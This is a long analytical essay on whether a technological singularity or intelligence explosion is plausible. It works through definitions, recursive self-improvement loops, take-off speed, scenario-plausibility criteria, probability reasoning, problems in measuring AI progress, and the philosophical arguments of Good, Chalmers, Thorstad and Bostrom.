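# How Plausible Is a Technological Singularity? Scenarios, Criteria and Evidence

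## What singularity scenarios claim

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that earlier ways of predicting or steering human affairs stop working. In most versions, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI) that helps to build better AI. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. It has been applied to history since at least 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not go on as before. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge began using the term in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it.

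The word "singularity" has picked up too many meanings over time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine and noted that some critics wanted to drop the word altogether. Much of the argument over whether a singularity is plausible comes from people using the word in different senses. Four meanings are enough to follow the debate.

### Four meanings of one word

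Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that prediction fails once technology produces an intelligence greater than ours, a point "where our models must be discarded". Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can test plans in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind greater than ours would have the same kind of advantage over us. Without such a mind, Vinge thought, even very rapid progress would bring only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. Vinge believed the greater intelligence could come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological enhancement of the human intellect. Other writers add brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain close enough to reproduce its behaviour.

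The strongest version of the claim that the future would be unpredictable is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind will do without being at least that smart. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with chess in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). To know where the computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The example also suggests a limit to the claim, because a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict, with some confidence, who will win.

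Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, held that technology grows exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next, and that the doubling time gradually shortens. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing speed that a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. If such trends continue, the twenty-first century would contain roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil's singularity is the steep part of this curve. It would look like a break in history to people living through it, although Kurzweil noted that there is no mathematical break, since growth stays finite throughout. Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil thought that people today can say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

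The statistician I. J. Good (1966) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design one better than itself. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this as the core meaning of "singularity", and most of the current debate is about it.

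In the remaining, mathematical sense of the word, a singularity is a finite date on which some quantity reaches infinity. Chalmers gives an example. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and human-level AI systems take over the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Under ordinary exponential growth, by contrast, a quantity that doubles every two years is finite on every date. Chalmers notes that physics rules out infinite speed but leaves room for speeds far above those of the human brain. Sandberg found few, if any, writers who think literal infinity plausible. He reads an infinity in a model as a sign that the model stops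 applying at some point before that date, possibly because some large change takes place. It is therefore a mistake to treat a formula that reaches infinity in a particular year as a forecast for that year, or to dismiss the whole subject because nothing real becomes infinite.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Kurzweil accepts acceleration but rejects unpredictability. Good's mechanism could operate for a while, then run into physical limits and stop well short of infinity. Vinge's singularity does not need acceleration, as a simple model in Sandberg's paper shows. In the model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence starts very low and rises by the same amount each year. People notice little for a long time because they are poor at distinguishing between sub-human levels of intelligence. The machines then pass through the fairly narrow human range,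 and greater-than-human intelligence comes as a shock even though the rate of progress never changed.

Yudkowsky concluded that the moderate versions of Vinge's, Kurzweil's and Good's claims support one another, while the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's computing trends smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that such minds leave the future predictable and do not change the pace of progress. The strong form of Vinge's claim contradicts the first assumption, and the strong form of Good's contradicts the second.

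The ambiguity still causes confusion. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity"; two months earlier Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only in its "foothills". Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that the two men used the same word for different positions, and that Altman had been more careful in a June 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version" of AI improving itself and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. Such announcements are hard to refute in Kurzweil's sense, since an exponential curve has no marked point at which the singularity begins. Good's sense is more demanding because it requires machines to be designing their successors, which can be checked.

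### One turn of the loop

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, with or without human help. Some writers use the term only when humans are not involved. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. It adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

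As a rough example of a single turn, suppose a company wants its next model to learn as much as the present one with half the compute (computing power).

1. Someone proposes changes to the training method that might achieve this.
2. Someone writes the code to try each change on a small model.
3. The experiments run, which takes chips and time however clever the experimenter is.
4. Someone reads the results, throws out the changes that failed or only seemed to work, and decides what to try next.
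5. The company combines the surviving changes in one large training run and tests the model that comes out.
6. The new model goes to work on the next round of proposals, code and analysis.

People can do all the work in steps 1 to 5, and until recently they did. Anthropic says its own staff handed over work to AI gradually. They wrote everything themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets of code from chatbots, then used agents (AI systems that act on a computer by themselves) to write whole files, and now delegate hours of work to agents that can pass parts of it on to other agents. The company says Claude already equals or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Claude is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue, so people still matter most in steps 1 and 4.

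Recursive self-improvement becomes an intelligence explosion only if it is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating and carries AI far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many further fissions each fission sets off. If every 100 improvements to AI make possible only 90 more of similar size, the next rounds bring 81 and then 73, and the process dies out after about a thousand improvements in all. If they make possible 110, each round is larger than the last until something stops it. People often confuse an explosion with a middle case, in which replacing human researchers with faster and more numerous AI researchers could give progress a large one-time boost, after which it continues at the new speed, or slows as ideas become harder to find. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*,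 call a big enough boost an explosion even when no further acceleration follows, but most of the dramatic consequences depend on the acceleration.

These scenarios end in superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual domains. Chalmers uses a stricter standard, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Speed alone may not be enough. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality, and he doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran for a thousand dog-years. The weak kind could still matter a great deal if millions of these fast minds were AI researchers.

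### Three loops at three speeds

The example above concerned software, which is only one input to AI. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops by what the AI improves, and these loops differ greatly in how long one cycle takes.

In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, training data and methods for getting more out of trained models. This does not require changing factories or moving physical goods. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improving an existing model takes much less time.

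In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work now done at Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. Better chips let developers train stronger models and run more copies of them, and those copies then work on the next chips. A new design can go into production within weeks, but developers need many of the new chips before they make much difference. Davidson and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that printing as many new chips as already exist would take about a year at recent rates, and somewhat less if developers only needed enough for their largest training runs. Manufacturing methods that require new factory equipment add further months.

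Every stage of the chip production loop is physical. Robots mine the materials, build the chip factories and run them, and the extra chips are used to train AI that designs better robots. A new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach the loops in the same order. AI companies have direct access to their own software work and can generate the data for automating it, but much chip expertise passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and chip production needs advanced robots, which have developed slowly. They call the division into three loops somewhat arbitrary, and the delays could shrink as AI gets better at the work that causes them. The division is still useful because people who argue about "the" intelligence explosion often mean different loops. A software intelligence explosion would happen on existing chips and could be over before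 anyone finished a new chip factory. If software improvements ran out before such an explosion, better chips, or vastly more of them, could still accelerate AI progress later. Evidence that the software loop is weak therefore counts much more against a sudden explosion than against a slow one.

### Timeline and take-off

Popular discussions of the singularity often confuse timelines with take-off speed. A timeline is the date when AI reaches a given level. Take-off speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. A hard take-off is very fast or abrupt, while a soft one is gradual enough for society to react, although writers disagree about where to draw the line.

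"Is the singularity near?" has no good one-word answer because it depends on both when human-level AI arrives and how quickly superintelligence follows. In one scenario, human-level AI arrives in 2080, after decades of disappointment, and superintelligence follows the next spring. The sceptics of the 2020s were right about the date, but people have only a few months to react. In another, the enthusiasts are right that human-level AI will arrive early, in 2028, but expensive experiments and a shortage of chips slow its improvement. Superintelligence does not come until 2060, which gives people a generation to adjust.

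Some forecasters have held such combinations of views. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it reasonable to suppose that much greater intelligence would follow within years. Vinge expected an early date and a fast change, perhaps "in the blink of an eye".

Predicting when human-level AI will arrive and predicting how fast take-off will be require different evidence. A run of unexpectedly good AI systems is a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but it does not show whether the next improvement will be easier or harder to find than the last, and take-off speed depends heavily on that. The timing of human-level AI can also affect take-off speed. Vinge thought the software for a human-level mind would be tricky to write, and so would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. If so, a later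 arrival could make take-off faster, because many powerful computers would already be available to the first human-level systems.

Take-off speed can also change during the take-off. In a scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, advances in software and chip design are not enough to accelerate AI progress, which also depends on building factories, a slow process. Progress at first is no faster than it was between 2020 and 2024. It then accelerates for as long as industry can expand, and ends up extremely fast. An observer who judged by the first few years would call this take-off soft, and might be badly unprepared for the later years.

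Even a hard take-off inside a laboratory would not by itself transform human affairs. Anthropic, which takes the possibility of full recursive self-improvement seriously, points out that even with more intelligence, people would still have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and could not hold an election earlier than a constitution allows. These are bottlenecks, steps that stay slow and limit overall progress however fast everything else becomes. A full singularity requires that such bottlenecks disappear or turn out not to matter much.

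For most of the idea's history, singularity scenarios concerned machines that nobody had built. AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the independent evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, with human researchers still in control. People have begun to collect evidence on whether the speed-up in existing systems will lead to further speed-ups.

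## What makes a scenario plausible rather than merely possible

It is easy to show that a singularity is possible, but much harder to show that one is probable. Most of the debate is about a claim between these two, that a scenario is "plausible", and writers seldom explain what they mean by that. How much the evidence from today's AI systems matters depends partly on which of these three claims it is meant to support.

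### Possible, plausible and probable

A scenario is possible if nothing rules it out. In *If and Then*, a critique of speculative writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, Nordmann (2007) complains that forecasters fail to distinguish physical from technical possibility. Anything that does not contradict the laws of nature is physically possible, but only what people can build is technically possible. Chalmers's point that physics allows speeds far above those of the human brain is about physical possibility. It does not settle whether or when anyone could build a mind that fast.

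In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues, who built scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona, propose that a scenario is plausible enough when it has sufficient evidence behind it to count as "occurrable". They distinguish plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability. For example, a story in which robots build chip factories overnight may be consistent but have no evidence to support it. A fire in a particular house this year is plausible but improbable.

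Some scenario planners avoid probabilities. The oil company Shell did so in the 1970s and 1980s because probabilities presuppose a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nobody can list everything that might happen over several decades. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds support for this approach in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be if something happened. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another. Surprise has no such limit, so someone could find both a fast take-off and a long stagnation unsurprising.

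Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, question distinctions that the field has accepted for decades, though they present their conclusions as tentative. Plausibility and probability are both useful in practice for assessing singularity scenarios. Plausibility is a reasonable test of whether a scenario deserves study, but a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for it also needs to know whether its probability is nearer 30% or 0.3%.

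Nordmann mainly objects to what he calls the "if and then". A writer suggests that a technology might arrive, draws a consequence that seems to demand action now, and by the end of the sentence is treating the possibility as a fact. One of his examples is the claim that if AI gives machines more and more agency, criminal law will have to change so that courts can hold them responsible for what they do. Readers then argue about criminal law without asking whether machines will have that kind of agency.

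Nordmann also accuses some futurists of reversing the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann compares this to creationists who want equal treatment for their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

Nordmann's complaint is fair against anyone who moves from "not impossible" to "likely". But Bostrom had concluded only that the possibility was important to consider, which is a much weaker claim. Nordmann's view that such AI "remains incredible" also looks less convincing in 2026, when AI does part of the work of building its successors, than it did in 2007. More generally, preparing for an unlikely outcome can be worthwhile if the outcome would be bad enough, and people who wait until a technology exists may have waited too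 long. This is a good reason to spend effort on a scenario, but it does not make the scenario more likely.

The burden of proof depends on the claim. Anyone who asserts that an intelligence explosion will happen, or that it will not, has to argue for that claim. Someone who only thinks the question is worth investigating has less to prove. The philosopher David Thorstad puts a heavy burden on those who predict an explosion because the growth they predict would be so unusual.

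### Six criteria

There is no agreed list of criteria for judging singularity scenarios. The six below come from different writers, some of whom were discussing other subjects.

The most basic criterion is that the claim should be specific enough to be wrong. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2010) put five questions to a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich, beginning with what the singularity hypothesis claims and whether anything could refute or corroborate it. "Progress will become astonishing" is too vague to be proved wrong. A testable claim would be "By the end of 2030, a leading AI company will develop a new model with no human researchers, and its models will be improving five times as fast as in 2025", although the second half is harder to check than it looks. Eden also asked whether a singularity would be a sudden break, like water turning to steam, or a drawn-out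 process like the "waves" of social change that the futurist Alvin Toffler described. Ten years of gradual change would count against a sudden break but not against a drawn-out process.

A plausible scenario also needs a mechanism, with a defence of each step. Nordmann asks forecasters to study the present conditions that decide whether their "if" can come true. He cites a projection in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 a few years later, and the projection was that similar progress might bring the speed of natural speech by 2020. The patients were controlling a device by concentrating hard, and Nordmann saw no existing trend leading from that to communicating thoughts as people do in speech. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion similarly need to explain how AI that carries out experiments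 well would become AI that chooses the right ones.

Wiek and colleagues ask for sufficient evidence, and it is easier to judge what is sufficient if a threshold is set before the results come in. Anthropic's safety policy sets one for "dramatic acceleration". After METR's report of November 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already, in a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Others may read the report differently, but they can argue about whether the company crossed the stated threshold.

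The scenario should survive the main objections to it. Chalmers allows for objections by making his premises hold only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop intervenes. This qualification is sensible, but the more exceptions a forecaster allows in advance, the harder it is to show that the forecast was wrong.

Eden also asked what evidence from the history of technology and from economic theory pointed to a singularity by 2050. Fit with the historical record is hard to use as a criterion because enthusiasts and sceptics can both cite the same record. In its early years, growth that will level off in an S-shaped curve looks much like exponential growth.

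For that reason, a scenario should also predict observable signs that its rivals do not. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for such signs. The research group took four measures of AI capability and fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted results over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of the measures, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure showed no speed-up, but it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would have been hard to detect.

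A one-time boost would produce roughly two straight lines, while the hyperbola represents a singularity. The result therefore slightly favours the boost. On any single measure, several other curves that rise faster than a straight line also did well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

### Multiplying the steps

A scenario comes true only if all its steps do, so their chances multiply. Suppose a singularity requires five things:

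1. AI takes over nearly all AI research.
2. Each round of improvements makes the next round come faster.
3. A shortage of chips for experiments does not stall the process.
4. The process continues until AI far exceeds human ability.
5. The results spread quickly enough to transform the wider world.

If a scenario requires five steps, and each has, for illustration, an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who considers every step likely should still expect the scenario to fail. Extra detail lowers the probability further. *AI 2027*, which narrates several years of AI progress in close detail, is less probable as a complete story than the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, even if the details make it feel more real.

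Multiplying the figures is valid only if each 80% is conditional on the earlier steps. The figure for step 3, for example, has to be the chance that chips do not stall the process *given that* steps 1 and 2 have happened. If the figures are unconditional, the answer could be anywhere from 80%, if the steps all succeed or fail together, to zero, if no two steps ever fail together, because the five 20% chances of failure then add up to 100%.

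People who want a low number can abuse the same method. If they split each of the five steps in two and give all ten parts an 80% chance, the combined probability falls to 11%, although nothing about the world has changed. If a step has an 80% chance and its two parts are equally likely, each part should get about 89%.

It is also easy to understate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If AI has already taken over AI research and each round of improvements is coming faster, several of today's doubts have turned out to be wrong, and the remaining steps may be more likely than they seem today. If the first step has an 80% chance, the second 90% and each of the others 95%, the whole scenario has a 62% chance.

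Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the chance of only one route. If the software loop stalls, better chips or many more chips might still produce an explosion later. Two independent routes with a 33% chance each would give a 55% chance that at least one succeeds. The real figure would probably be lower, since the same obstacle could block both.

### Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

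Sceptics often answer singularity claims by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Probability theory shows how far this is right. Suppose someone initially gives the hypothesis a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, and then sees a result that is 20 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds become 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%.

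Evidence of that strength would raise a 50% probability to 95%, but here it leaves the hypothesis probably false. Getting from 1% to 50% takes evidence that is 99 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and getting there from one in a million takes evidence about a million times more likely. The slogan is correct to that extent, but people are wrong to use it to dismiss anything short of overwhelming proof, because a rise from 1% to 17% could easily change what a government ought to do. Strong evidence can also come from several modest results. Three independent results, each five times more likely if the hypothesis is true, would together multiply the odds by 125 and raise the probability from 1% to 56%.

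"Extraordinary" can also mean either improbable or having large consequences. An intelligence explosion would have extraordinary consequences, but that alone does not make it improbable. The starting probability of 1% needs as much defence as the evidence, and people who disagree about the singularity often disagree about that figure.

The results must also be independent, which is rare in AI testing. Lizka Vaintrob suggests in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) showing the same trend may amount to something like three data points. How much a result supports a scenario also depends on the alternative explanation. The Indian Express reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is evidence that AI helps with AI research, but a one-time boost could also explain it, so it does little to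 show that an explosion is under way.

### Faster on what scale?

Eden's last question was what, if anything, is accelerating, and which metrics support the idea. To answer it, one has to compare the size of recent and earlier gains, which requires an interval scale, where one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Finishing positions in a race do not form such a scale, because the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or by an hour.

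Whether AI progress is accelerating can depend on the unit used to measure it. For example, four AI models released a year apart might handle tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The yearly gains grow from 1 hour to 2 and then 4, so progress measured in hours is accelerating, but it is steady when measured in doublings because task length doubles once each year.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no good interval scale for AI capability. A pupil who gets six answers out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. Similarly, benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is more capable, but not by how much. A jump of ten points may reflect a large advance or just a cluster of similar questions.

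Combining many benchmarks helps only partly. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale by estimating how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates that a model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a coding benchmark, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. The same improvement can therefore look gradual on one test and sudden on another.

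In theory the index corrects for this, and Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that the spacing depends on an assumption, because the index uses a standard S-shaped curve to relate a model's ability to its expected score. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the data about as well. Lewis accepts that switching to one of them would leave the broad trend much the same, but it would change the size of individual gaps. A more serious problem is that the method assumes a curve of the same basic shape for every benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles or science questions.

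Lewis also suspects that changes in the tests explain part of the speed-up that Epoch AI found around 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. By Lewis's rough calculation, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the models may have improved faster and the tests changed at the same time by coincidence.

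Time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI system can complete, look more promising because hours are real units, but capability may not rise in proportion to them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that single update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this hard to believe and proposes that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady progress in AI shows up as exponential growth in time horizons. The measurements are also rough. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes Opus 4.6's figure of about 12 hours.

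These doubts also apply to METR's finding about Anthropic, since METR measured the speed-up on the company's own version of the index. "Twice as fast" means that scores have been climbing twice as steeply, which is not the same as capability growing twice as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

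One reader who replied to Lewis's post wrote that basically everyone working on these measures agrees with the criticism. Another argued that the index and the time horizon show the same progress in different units, so the index's straight line does not conflict with the time horizon's steep curve.

The best reply to Lewis is that some of the important questions do not require a scale of general capability. Vaintrob, who makes a similar criticism of benchmarks, is less critical of quantities with natural units, such as the time that AI saves people or the profits that AI agents earn. Compute is another. Researchers can ask how much compute a new model needs to match an old one, and whether each halving of that amount takes less time than the last. This comes close to asking whether a software intelligence explosion has begun, without requiring anyone to decide how intelligent the models are.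 Lewis's objection still applies to the question of whether the process would end in superintelligence. Measures of efficiency alone cannot show that it would, because a model that is ten times as efficient is not necessarily ten times as capable.

Lewis thinks economic measures are perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress, and they also show a speed-up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Although dollars are a good unit, the combined figure can mislead because its growth speeds up as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies start with revenues of 9 and 1 and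 grow threefold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

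## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Philosophers debated an intelligence explosion long before anyone could measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Some critics deny that machines will ever match human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that they may come close, but disputes the rapid self-improvement that is supposed to follow. The main dispute is whether each generation of AI would improve on the last by enough, and for long enough, to far surpass people.

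### Good's missing premise

Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design one better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on, so Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good's argument implies a series of machines, each better than the one before, but such a series can continue forever without producing an explosion. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, the machines' abilities might follow the sequence 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on, which always increases but never reaches 2. To rule this out, Good needed the unstated premise that each improvement in intelligence brings a comparable improvement in the ability to design intelligence.

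A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered a parody that shows how much depends on this premise. Chalmers retold it in his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his original article. Suppose people train a superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers notes that a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the limits of the human brain would probably make the gains shrink. Designing AI may differ from teaching in this respect, but Good's argument gives no reason to think so.

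### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, long periods he chose to make the argument easier to defend. Every step holds only "absent defeaters", such as disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of interest in building successors, and deliberate prevention. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was that people or machines would choose not to continue.

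Chalmers's main argument that human-level AI is possible was based on brain emulation. He argued that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, that people will eventually be able to simulate those parts, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The physicist Roger Penrose had objected that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answered that engineers could build those processes into an artificial system. The philosopher John Searle had objected that a simulation might not understand anything. Chalmers set this objection aside by defining intelligence by behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

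Chalmers also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. We would not notice that luck, because nobody exists to ask the question on planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence. Chalmers took the objection seriously and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. This first step is less controversial now than it was in 2010, because AI already helps develop its successors.

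The step from human-level AI to something better depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers says the method must be "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same problem, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that this step needs only a small extension, enough to surpass the best humans, and that later systems would find new methods. It would also be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the highest possible intelligence.

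Chalmers gives a more exact version of Good's reasoning for the step to superintelligence. The first AI beyond human level exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount, δ. It builds a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, and the successor does the same. Because each step is at least δ, enough steps will reach any level of intelligence. For example, if δ is 10% and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 steps are enough, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

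The argument is valid if every machine can exceed its creator's intelligence by at least δ. Chalmers supports this with the proportionality thesis, which holds that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is a single comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability led Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

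Thorstad has two good answers to this. First, the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it provides little evidence about whether gains would stay proportionate over dozens of generations. Second, it relies on treating intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. It is also unclear whether the difference in design ability was small, or whether Turing's machines could design anything.

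Chalmers had partly anticipated the second answer. He showed that the argument works without a general notion of intelligence, provided that increases in some ability bring proportionate increases in the power to create systems with more of that ability. Programming might be such an ability. This version avoids confusing intelligence with design ability, but someone still has to show that gains in programming ability would keep bringing proportionate gains in the power to create better programmers. It also leaves open whether AI that became vastly better at programming would become much better at science or at making peace.

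Few of the 26 commentators addressed this question. The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that three IQ points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers cannot create machines that belong to a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers replied that mice and Einstein may belong to the same class, so that class may also include intelligence far above Einstein's. He was disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that the success of his argument depended largely on it.

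### When the gains shrink

Chalmers himself describes how the thesis might fail. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. AI would keep improving forever, but its total gain would approach a limit of about 21%, even with each increase compounding on the last.

Intelligence can grow without limit even if the gain in each generation shrinks towards zero. For example, if the gain is 10% in the first generation, 5% in the second, 3⅓% in the third, and 10% divided by *n* in the *n*th, intelligence eventually passes any level. But this growth is too slow to be an explosion. Intelligence would need about 620 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to reach 100 times its starting level, which would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe at one generation a second.

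How far the series gets in a reasonable time therefore matters more than whether it has a ceiling. That depends partly on how long each generation takes. With steady gains of 10% and one generation a year, intelligence would take 49 years to grow a hundredfold. If each generation instead took 10% less time than the one before, starting from one year, infinitely many generations would fit into ten years. Chalmers covers speed with a separate premise that AI systems beyond human level will run on much faster hardware than the brain.

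McDermott thought that shrinking gains made Chalmers's argument invalid, because exponentially smaller steps approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined the steps so that none could be smaller than a fixed amount, δ. Chalmers was right about the logic, but McDermott's example still shows how the crucial premise could be false. Whether it is false depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which neither of them had measured.

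Chalmers thought that even if intelligence levelled off, greater speed could have some of the same effects as greater intelligence. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a being might not think more deeply than the best humans, but it would be far more powerful than any of them.

### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced the series of machines with a rate of growth:

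**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit.

Suppose an AI system does its own design work, and doubling its intelligence doubles the effort it supplies. If recalcitrance (the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit) rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential, which may still be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Under this assumption about effort, intelligence can reach infinity on a finite date only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom assumes that it falls in inverse proportion,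 so that a system twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve by one more unit.

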